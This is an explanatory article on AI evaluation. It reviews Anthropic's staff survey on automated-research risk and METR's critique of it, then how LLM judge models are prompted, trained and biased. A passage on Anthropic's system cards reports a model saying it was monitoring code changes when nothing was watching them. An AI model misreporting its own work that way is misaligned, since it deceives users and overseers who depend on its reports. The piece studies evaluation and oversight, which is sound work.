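Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with these, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported a final result of zero out of 16.

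The company acknowledged that the case for saying the model hadn't crossed the threshold was more tenuous than for any earlier model, and that it hadn't decided in advance how many "yes" answers would count against that conclusion. It had also promised that, whatever the survey found, it would write the risk report required for a model that crossed the threshold, so that compliance wouldn't depend on such a subjective judgement. That promise was probably the best safeguard in the process, because it reduced what anyone could gain from a convenient answer.

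### METR's objections

The same survey supported the claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that claim and published two versions of its review in May. METR (2026) assessed the report as Anthropic originally wrote it, while *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR graded each objection by how much doubt it cast on the report's claims.

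| Feature of the survey | METR's objection | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | The answer could mean any probability from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff estimated what AI could do in their own jobs | People are often poorly calibrated about this | Significant |
| One of the five never directly answered after the follow-up | Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant; dropped from the updated review |
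| The title and opening lines said the survey would help rule the threshold in or out | This may have nudged staff towards ruling it out | Minor |
| Only staff whose answers implied more risk got follow-up messages | People may feel more pressure in a conversation to give a reassuring answer | Minor |
| 16 responses | A small sample is weak evidence | Minor |

The objection to the answer options is the most damaging. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, which is far from a very low risk, the result would still have been zero out of 16. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

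If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff, which they weren't, zero out of 16 would be compatible with up to about 19% of the staff disagreeing, by the Wilson interval. A larger survey would measure more precisely what staff believe, but they could still all be wrong.

METR had a particular reason to doubt their calibration. In a trial it published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers estimated that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Those were early-2025 tools, so the figures don't apply to Opus 4.6, but staff could still misjudge how much a model helps them. If Anthropic's staff overrated the model in the same way, they would have been more likely to say that it could replace a researcher, so insiders may not always play down risk.

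The follow-ups deserved a more serious rating than "minor", at least as a matter of method. Some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, but nobody checked with them. Rechecking only the answers on one side can move the count in only one direction. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. It also proposed describing the missing answer more accurately, by saying that one person did not directly answer and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups.

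Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report's evidence. It also pointed out that AI might greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction, a possibility that no survey about replacing researchers could rule out.

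### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic repeated the survey with 18 people for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card it published on 7 April 2026. By then METR had sent it a draft list of objections, though neither organisation says these prompted the changes. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. In February, the numbers had fallen after Anthropic discussed the answers with respondents. Anthropic suspected they would fall this time too if it did so again, but it didn't hold those discussions.

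Reporting the raw answers was an improvement. Staff opinion had hardly moved between the two models, from five out of 16 in the first answers in February to five out of 18. A reader who saw only the headline figures, zero out of 16 and then five out of 18, might think it had shifted sharply.

Anthropic also stopped relying mainly on the survey. A revised policy had replaced the entry-level threshold with a higher one. A model crosses the new threshold if it can substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The main evidence that Mythos Preview did not cross it was the company's daily experience of using the model. The executive responsible for the safety policy made the judgement after talking to employees and watching their work, and Anthropic admitted that it was hard to make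 the basis clear to outsiders. The new method was worse than the survey in that respect, because METR had been able to criticise the survey's questions.

To make up for this, Anthropic began publishing examples of the model's mistakes. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, reports no new survey, because the model was less capable than Mythos Preview. Instead, it gives five examples from about 5,600 sessions. In one, the model repeatedly said it was watching a set of code changes for problems when nothing was watching them, and the user kept finding the problems first. The system card for Mythos 5, from June, drew on the 886 everyday uses described earlier and counted the cases in each group of mistakes.

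Outsiders can argue about examples like these, so they are more useful than an opinion. But Anthropic chose them to support its conclusion and gave no human comparison. New researchers also forget instructions and say they have checked things when they haven't. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that the failures in the company's next risk report, from August, didn't seem worse than he would expect from a junior employee. He also wrote that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say that AI could fully replace junior staff within several months.

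Anthropic's most promising replacement for staff opinion is a test called CoBench. It puts a model into a copy of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A grading model then compares its answer with the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. thezvi reports that the best model in the August report, a model Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%.

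Staff impressions influence how Anthropic interprets CoBench scores. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5, but employees found it somewhat more useful for the kind of work CoBench tests. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artefact, perhaps because the model ran shorter investigations. That is plausible, but a test can't serve as a check on staff impressions if the company trusts its staff whenever they disagree with the test.

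### Wording, blinding and distance

METR's simplest recommendation was to word questions neutrally. One table in the February survey was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which reveals the expected answer. Nobody tested how much this mattered, and 16 people would have been too few for a test, because comparing two groups of eight would detect only an enormous effect. A team that scores hundreds of outputs can easily test the effect of wording by asking half of its raters to confirm that each reply is correct and the other half to look for errors, then comparing how many planted failures each group catches.

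Blinding works well when raters score individual replies but badly when they score whole models. Raters can score a reply without knowing which version wrote it, but employees who have used a model for weeks know which one they are judging. Hiding the version also doesn't remove raters' loyalty to the company's product. Mixing in replies from human agents or a competitor's assistant would help with that, as long as the style doesn't give them away. Neither method stops confident wording from swaying raters, because the wording is part of the reply.

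Raters from outside the product team have less to gain from a good score. Anthropic's earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but in February it took a step toward using such raters by deliberately including people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. They reported a median productivity gain of 100%, which was smaller than the heavy users had reported. But as Anthropic notes, people need substantial experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it, and the heaviest users have the most. METR has asked that future surveys state how much access each person had and for how long, which would at least let readers judge whether respondents had enough experience.

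Scoring replies about late cards requires much less experience with the model, so the bank could use support agents from another product line. They would know the bank's customers and rules without having built the assistant. But as employees, they might still share the bank's assumptions about what customers will put up with. If the bank rechecks disputed failures, it should also recheck a random set of passes.

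### Outside evaluators with inside access

An outside evaluator has less stake in the answer but usually sees less of the evidence. For its review of the February report, METR received a confidential supplement, the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups, but Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. It had begun a broader pilot in the same month with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

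METR's later work on Mythos 5.1 shows how outside testing can supplement staff reports. METR had access to the model for ten business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. On METR's own tasks, the model did very well when success was easy to measure but fell below expert level on the two that needed the most judgement, which matched the employee's impressions. Anthropic's technical staff had also reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but METR suspected that this estimate was too high.

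For both assessments, METR relied partly on what Anthropic chose to share. It judged the February follow-ups from Anthropic's summaries, and Anthropic also supplied the benchmark scores for Mythos 5.1. Evaluators working inside the company could check this evidence themselves.

Even evaluators with that kind of access wouldn't be fully independent, because the company would still choose who gets in. After months of working alongside staff, they might also start to see things as the staff do. A company might not ask for an outside view at all. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but hadn't, and recommends that it request one next time.

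A bank can have a support assistant checked with far less access than this. It could give an outside reviewer the tracking records for about 50 conversations its staff have already scored, withhold the staff scores until the reviewer finishes, and agree beforehand to keep the reviewer's scores even if they are embarrassing.

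## How a judge model is made

An outside reviewer might rescore 50 conversations, but a bank that wants to score every conversation needs a judge model. The bank can prompt a general-purpose model to act as the judge or train a specialised one. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends prompting for its own example because prompting takes less work than the alternatives and can give excellent results.

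### A short judge prompt

This invented prompt covers one item in the bank's rubric, whether the reply gives the delivery date. Code fills in the parts in curly brackets for each conversation.

> Decide whether the reply gives the customer the courier's delivery date. Ignore tone, length and everything else.
>
> PASS: the reply gives the courier's date as an estimate.
> FAIL: the reply gives a different date, leaves the date out or presents it as a promise.
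> UNKNOWN: the tracking record contains no delivery date.
>
> Tracking record: {record}
> Conversation so far: {conversation}
> Reply to judge: {reply}
>
> First compare the reply with the tracking record in one or two sentences. Then choose a verdict. Return only this JSON object:
> {"reason": "...", "verdict": "PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN"}

The prompt gives the judge one criterion and an instruction to ignore everything else, because otherwise the judge might fail a correct reply for sounding cold. The Chrome guide likewise has one judge check only whether a company motto suits the brand and a separate judge check for offensive language. One example of a pass for brand fit is "Lift big or be a loser", for a gym that wants an aggressive tone.

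The tracking record is the evidence, which the judge needs as much as a human rater does.

The judge gives its reason before its verdict because a language model writes its output in order, so only a reason written first can influence the verdict. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), asking two older OpenAI models for an explanation first raised accuracy on one test from 64% to 70% for GPT-3.5 and from 76% to 77% for GPT-4. According to the Chrome guide, this instruction is less important for models that already reason at length before they answer. Staff can also use the reason to find out why the judge failed a reply, although a plausible reason doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

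The fixed output format lets code count the verdicts without having to interpret free text. JSON is a standard format for this.

The bank also has to choose the model that will read the prompt, and the model that writes best isn't always the best judge. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 general-purpose models by how well they compared pairs of conversations, and Claude Opus 4.7 came well below Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Long deliberation didn't guarantee a good result. Many middle-ranked models used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, per comparison, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with about 1,700. The Chrome guide suggests starting with a powerful model to set a high standard and then trying smaller ones, or the other way round.

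### Adding a rubric, a reference answer or examples

A detailed rubric can make a judge model agree much more closely with expert graders. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, adding a detailed rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62. The judge still scored the agents' work higher than the experts did.

A reference answer helps most when a question has one correct result, as Zheng and colleagues found with mathematics. It can make the judge too strict with open-ended replies. For example, if the reference answer offers a replacement card, the judge may fail a good reply that doesn't. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) found that giving GPT-4 reference answers changed its scores for most of the answers it had already judged. Because adding references changes the standard, a bank shouldn't compare a pass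 rate scored with them to last month's rate scored without them.

Adding worked examples to a judge model's prompt can reduce its accuracy. When Huang and colleagues added two to four randomly chosen examples, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 76% to 65%. GPT-3.5 improved by six points on the same test but lost three on another. Huang and colleagues describe examples as a large improvement for both models, but their figures don't support this. Borderline examples, chosen to show where a pass becomes a fail, might work better than random ones, but the bank should score the same answers with and without them before deciding whether to use them.

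The bank could also split a broad question into several narrow ones, each with its own prompt. Dev and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from this, but splitting shows which requirement a reply failed and lets staff check each judge separately. It also multiplies the number of calls. One set of science questions in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had rubrics averaging 7.5 items. With rubrics of that length, scoring 200 replies would take 1,500 calls.

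### Panels and repeated votes

A panel of different judge models that votes on each answer should be more accurate than one judge, provided that the judges make different mistakes. Often they don't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

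9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), so no method of counting votes could have recovered the right answer on those items. If the judges' errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

By the same formula, three judges with equally correlated errors would be worth 1.7 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. A company that wants a panel should probably stop at three and choose models from different developers, although these may still make the same errors.

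Asking one model the same question several times is a weaker version of a panel. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found only modest gains from taking the majority of five or 16 verdicts from the same judge. It may be better to ask the judge once for the probability that the answer is good. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on records of AI agents using websites. They measured how often a judge scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 91% when it reasoned and then stated a probability, but only 69% when its score was its share of "success" votes in ten tries.

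### From JudgeLM to Prometheus 2

A specialised judge usually starts as an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. The judge's developers collect questions, answers and judgements of those answers, and train the model to produce similar judgements.

JudgeLM was one of the first models trained as a judge. Zhu and colleagues collected 105,000 questions, with answers from 11 models. For each question, they picked two answers at random and had GPT-4 score both and explain its scores. They trained models of three sizes on 100,000 of these examples and kept the rest for testing. To stop the judge from favouring whichever answer came first, they added a copy of each example with the order reversed. They also mixed examples with and without reference answers, because a judge trained on only one kind did badly on the other.

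JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is higher than the agreement between humans on MT-Bench, which is at most 82%. But the comparison makes JudgeLM look better than it is, because a model trained to imitate GPT-4 will share many of its mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as agreement.

The Prometheus models were meant to apply whatever criteria the user wrote. The first was trained on 1,000 scoring rubrics and 20,000 instructions, with five answers to each instruction, one for every score from 1 to 5. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, turned the same data into pairwise comparisons. Five answers make ten pairs, and the existing scores already showed which answer in each pair was better, so GPT-4 only had to write the explanations. They trained one judge on the scores and another on the pairs, then combined the two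 sets of weights:

θ = α × θ(scores) + (1 − α) × θ(pairs)

Here θ is a model's weights and α is the share taken from the first judge. The larger of the two combined models could both score answers and compare them. On the only scoring test with human ratings, its scores had a correlation of 0.56 with those ratings, compared with 0.57 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.68 for GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues tested how well such judges work on data unlike their training data. They ran four, including JudgeLM and the first Prometheus, on one another's tests. On Prometheus's own test, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. On another judge's pairwise test, Prometheus chose correctly only 29% of the time, or 45% when it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores. GPT-4 chose correctly 76% of the time. On multi-turn conversations,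 none of the four did better than 55%, while GPT-4 reached 67%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned the models into classifiers for one kind of task. When they rewrote the instructions to ask about a single quality, such as factual accuracy, two judges' verdicts were about as accurate as before, so the models seemed to be ignoring the new instructions. After similar training, DeBERTa, a much smaller model that can only classify text, did almost as well as JudgeLM on JudgeLM's own test. Two years later, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* still found the problem when it tested Prometheus 2 and other specialised judges.

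### Pairs that differ in one respect

Good and bad answers in the early training data differed in many ways at once. If the passing replies in a bank's data are also longer and more polite, the judge may learn to reward length and politeness.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. For every labelled answer, a language model writes a second answer to the same question that should get the opposite verdict but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the original is "It should reach you by Friday", the second might be "It will definitely reach you by Friday". Another model then compares the two answers in both orders. If it doesn't confirm the intended verdict both times, the first model tries again, and after several failures the researchers drop the item. The researchers train the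 judge on the original pass-or-fail examples and the new pairs together, but in use it scores single answers.

Zangooei and colleagues trained separate judges for six criteria, all based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Adding the pairs to the training data raised the average score from 87.9 to 90.4 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight. Combining separately trained judges, the method Kim and colleagues used, gave only 86.6. Zangooei and colleagues explain that combining moves every model weight the same fraction of the way towards the pairwise judge, even where the pairs provide no useful information. Kim and colleagues had found that combining worked better than training on both kinds of data at once, but they built their pairs differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

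### Three ways to train on the same examples

Suppose the bank has 5,000 replies about late cards, each with a verdict it trusts. It could use them in three ways.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the judge to imitate good judgements. A stronger "teacher" model judges each reply several times and explains its reasoning. The bank discards judgements with the wrong verdict, and training makes the judge more likely to produce the rest, word by word. The judge also learns the teacher's habits this way.

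**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** also uses the wrong judgements. Each training example pairs a correct judgement, y⁺, with an incorrect one, y⁻, of the same reply, and training reduces this quantity:

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

π is the probability that the judge being trained would write the judgement, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the correct judgement becomes more likely relative to the incorrect one, and β controls how close the judge stays to its starting point.

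**Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts** needs no teacher. In a common version called GRPO, the judge writes several judgements of the same reply, say eight. Each gets 1 point if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight are right, each correct judgement gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the positive-scoring judgements more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and that reply contributes nothing to the training.

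The reward can penalize more serious mistakes more heavily. Gan and colleagues subtracted extra points when the judge rejected a successful attempt. A bank that worries more about missing wrong dates could instead subtract extra points when the judge passes a bad reply. Both rewards depend only on the verdict, so a judge may learn to reach the right one through bad reasoning.

Raychev and colleagues compared training methods on a 4-billion-parameter model that chose the better of two short stories. It began at 60.0% accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

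The "correct" verdicts came from a 32-billion-parameter judge, not from people. Raychev and colleagues had trained that judge to predict which story got more votes on Reddit, and it matched the votes 79% of the time. The small judge agreed with the large one 83.2% of the time, so if their errors were unrelated, it would match the votes only about 69% of the time (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21). Training did improve the small judge, but the gain mostly shows that a small model can learn to copy a larger one's preferences.

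Other results favour reinforcement learning less clearly. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that judges trained only by reinforcement learning did worse than judges of similar size that had started with supervised fine-tuning. When Gan and colleagues trained on records of agents using software tools, supervised fine-tuning raised their ranking measure from 80% to 90%, and reinforcement learning then barely changed it. A company with limited time should probably begin with supervised fine-tuning and add reinforcement learning only if the judge still makes too many mistakes on new examples.

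Xie and colleagues tested a lighter method that doesn't change the language model's weights. They trained a simple classifier to read the model's internal state just before it would have answered and predict whether a reply satisfied a rubric item. On science questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 out of 1 when it wrote its verdicts and 0.84 when the classifier read them from its internal state. GPT-4o provided the reference labels. Human auditors who checked 100 answers to general questions agreed with about 91% of GPT-4o's labels.

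In the same study, fine-tuning the whole model raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the general questions from 52% to 90% but lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 89% to 85%. A model that already judges well can get worse with training, so the bank needs to compare the trained judge with the original.

### How long a trained judge lasts

Companies replace their assistants often, and a judge trained on last year's answers may not judge this year's well. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sets of questions with known answers, one of 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems and one of 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology.

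The study divided the models that wrote the answers into two groups. The weak group, mostly older models such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems at the first attempt. The strong group, mostly newer or larger models such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style.

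The researchers trained three base models as judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. They used GPT-4o as the teacher and trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a combination of the two. They trained one version of each judge on the weak models' answers and another on the strong models' answers. A judge got credit for an item only if it chose the right answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score about 25%.

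The combined recipe usually gave the best results. These are its scores on mathematics problems that the judges hadn't seen in training.

| Base model | Trained on older answers, judging older ones | Same judge, judging newer ones | Retrained on newer answers, judging newer ones | Untrained, judging newer ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 27.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 29.1% |
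| Mistral-24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 38.0% |

Across all three recipes, judges trained on older answers lost 0.9 to 6.2 points when judging newer ones. On the multiple-choice questions, where the researchers tested only two of the base models, the loss was 0.1 to 1.8 points.

Most of these losses seem to come from the newer answers being harder to judge, not from the judges' training being out of date. On the newer mathematics answers, trained judges lost an average of 3.6 points and untrained models lost 3.5. Singh and colleagues interpret the losses differently, as evidence that the judges don't cope well with newer models.

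Retraining is a better test because it compares two judges on the same answers. Judges retrained on newer mathematics answers beat the old ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They also remained usable on older answers, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the old judges. Training an old judge further on newer answers worked less well. Singh and colleagues write that further training largely removed the need to start again, but in their results these judges were about four points less accurate than judges trained from scratch on the newer answers.

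The judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on new answers. They were less accurate on unseen mathematics questions than on fresh answers to questions they had trained on in all but one case, by up to 10.2 points. The untrained models lost at most 1.7 points, so this time the training was mainly responsible. The judges had probably learned something about the particular problems as well as how to judge.

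Even so, Mistral-24B trained on older answers scored 65% on newer ones, compared with 38% without training. Replies about late cards differ from competition mathematics, so a bank can't assume that its own judge's score would fall by a similar amount. It should test the judge on fresh conversations whenever it changes the assistant, and keep the test questions out of the training data.

### Specialised judges against current general models

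Two studies from autumn 2026 compared small, specially trained judges with general models much more recent than GPT-4, the earlier standard of comparison. In both studies, the small judges did well on narrow tasks.

| Test | Trained judge | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Zangooei and colleagues: six pass-or-fail criteria, macro-F1 | Qwen3-8B: 90.4 | GPT 5.6: 76.1; Gemini 3.6 Flash: 78.6 |
| Gan and colleagues: agents using software tools, ranking measure | 4-billion-parameter judge: 90% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 79%; Claude Sonnet 5: 85% |
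| Gan and colleagues: agents using websites, ranking measure | 4-billion-parameter judge: 92% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 93%; Claude Sonnet 5: 91% |

Zangooei and colleagues' result probably overstates the advantage of trained judges. The general models ran once, on a prompt without examples, while the trained judges had learned from examples in the same datasets what counts as a pass. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 74.5, nearly the same as GPT 5.6, which suggests that the general models lacked knowledge of the datasets' standards rather than ability. A more detailed prompt could have supplied some of that knowledge. Leaving out one unusual criterion, "AI-ness", also cuts the lead over GPT 5.6 from 14 points to about 9. Both general models in the table beat the trained judge at checking whether an assistant had filled in a software tool's settings correctly.

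Gan and colleagues also measured how many of the agents' attempts each judge could reject automatically while keeping wrongful rejections within a 10% limit. On the website tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol could reject 70% of attempts and the small judge 59%, but GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 100 times as much per decision. On the tool tasks, the small judge could reject 30%, and neither general model could reject any within the limit. These results come from one training run, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

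No judge did well on one set of code repairs, where hidden tests decided whether a repair worked. The judges saw only the agent's work, and training couldn't make up for not seeing the test results.

In a broader test, *JudgePanel* compared many specialised judges with general models on four benchmarks and found that the specialised judges had no consistent advantage. Llama-3.3-70B, an older general model, beat the specialised DeepSeek-GRM-27B on all four, although it is more than twice as large. The project's own trained judge ranked first, so good training can still help, but a company can't assume that a downloaded judge will beat a general model just because it was trained for judging.

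### When training pays

The best reason for a company to train its own judge is that it has a large volume of text to score. *FairJudge* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote 1,000 full judgements in just under 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card, or about 85,000 a day. A large general model can be much slower at that scale. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge web pages and games, and the main bottleneck was how quickly the provider could process requests. Such a limit would affect a bank that checks every reply before sending it, but not one that scores 200 conversations a week.

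Privacy is another common reason. Conversations about late cards contain names and addresses, and a bank may not want to send them to another company. Some companies also want a judge that stays the same. Xie and colleagues point out that a measurement made with a closed model can be repeated only while the provider keeps the same version available. If the provider retires that version, the bank can no longer tell whether a change in the pass rate came from the assistant or the judge.

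But an untrained open model can also run on the bank's own computers and stay the same for years. The web-page project tried one, Qwen3.8-27B, and its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with human scores. The human-scored set covered only ten prompts, with seven or eight models' work on each, so the estimate is rough. The slightly older Qwen3.6-27B did worse, so the choice of open model matters. A bank worried only about privacy or a fixed version should try a good open model with a careful prompt before it trains anything.

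Training also requires labels. Gan and colleagues used 2,600 labelled records for the tool tasks and 914 for the website tasks. At 25 records an hour, staff would need 104 hours to label the first set and about 37 to label the second, plus time to label a separate test set. The judge would also learn the staff's mistakes, such as any tendency to pass wrong answers that sound confident.

The rubric should also be stable before training starts. If staff decide that "It will definitely be there on Friday" should fail, they can add a line to a prompted judge's instructions that afternoon, but with a trained judge they may have to relabel old replies, train again and repeat the tests. A bank could begin with a prompted judge, correct the rubric as disagreements come up, and later train a small judge for the criteria that have stopped changing and need checking thousands of times a day.

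## How judge models go wrong

Whether the bank prompts a judge model or trains one, some of the judge's errors will be systematic. A bias towards longer answers, or towards answers from a particular model, can make the worse version of an assistant win.

The bank can test for some of these biases without human scores by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of two replies, and checking whether the verdict changes. To test whether a judge is lenient or favours related models, the bank needs answers whose quality it already knows.

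### Answer order

In a pairwise comparison, a judge may favour an answer because of where it appears, which researchers call position bias. To detect it, the bank has the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

In an invented example, a bank has a judge model compare 200 pairs of replies, then swaps the order of the replies in each pair and runs it again. A different reply wins after the swap in 30 pairs, so the verdict changes with order in 30 / 200 = 15% of pairs, give or take five percentage points. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which the bank can measure by running the same order twice.

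The direction of the flips also matters. Suppose the judge chose the first reply in 24 of the 30 pairs and the second in the other six. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would produce a split that uneven only about once in 700 tries, so this judge is biased towards the first position. If the two versions were equally good and the bank always put the new one first, the new one would win 109 of 200 comparisons, a lead of nine percentage points. With a 15–15 split, the judge would have no position bias, but its verdicts on those 30 pairs would still be worthless.

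Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran swap tests on 21 judge models and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even, so some of these judges may do better in normal use.

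The order of the replies tends to matter more when the comparison is hard. Norman and colleagues counted flips for 16 judges and found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set. A bank should run its own swap test on replies of similar quality, since those are the comparisons it will need the judge for.

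Repeating the same comparison doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias in the study and also the most stable verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 across repeated runs.

Showing the judge two identical answers isn't a good test of position bias either. A judge can easily call identical answers a tie, but it may still choose by position when the answers differ and the choice is close. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges with identical answers and called position bias negligible, yet one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a strong position bias in Norman and colleagues' test.

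The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts disagree. In Soumik's tests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human raters on 400 MT-Bench comparisons from 63.5% to 68.2%. But it lowered all five judges' accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Much of the difference probably comes from how ties are scored on the two benchmarks. Human raters had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the five judges initially called only 3% or 4% ties. Extra ties therefore brought those judges closer to the humans. On LLMBar, every tie counted as a mistake because one answer was always better.

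If the verdict on a pair flips when the replies swap places, it makes sense to treat the pair as undecided, not as evidence that the replies are equally good. If the bank needs only an overall win rate, it can judge each pair once in a random order. The judge's preference for one position then cancels out on average, although individual verdicts remain unreliable. Pointwise scoring avoids the problem because the judge sees only one reply at a time.

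### Length

A judge model has a length bias when it gives answers higher scores for extra words that add nothing. Favouring longer answers isn't necessarily wrong, because they often contain more useful information.

Recent studies disagree about how strongly judge models prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they suggest that standard pairwise tests no longer need to emphasise length. Soumik had five of the same models compare 50 answers, averaging 64 words, with expanded versions that averaged 178 words and added elaboration but no new facts. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so zero means no preference.

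| Judge | Correlation with length, Norman and colleagues | Preference for the longer version, Soumik |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Both sets of results could be right. The answers in MT-Bench differ in quality as well as length, so length may rarely decide which one wins, while Soumik's padded pairs differ in little besides length. The correlation also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, which makes the padded pairs the better test of bias. But there are only 50 of them, so the margin of error is as much as 0.28. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are therefore compatible with no preference, and the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline.

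The judges favored longer answers when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

None of Soumik's remedies reliably reduced the preference for padding. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before its verdict raised its score for that preference from −0.04 to +0.26, perhaps because a longer answer gives the judge more points to credit. A narrow criterion, like the one in the bank's judge prompt, should help more. The bank can test this by adding polite filler to 50 replies and comparing the pass rates with and without it.

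### Formatting

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. He presented answers with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown.

People might also find formatted answers easier to read, in which case preferring them wouldn't be a bias. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. A second volunteer picked the first answer all 30 times, and Soumik excluded those results.

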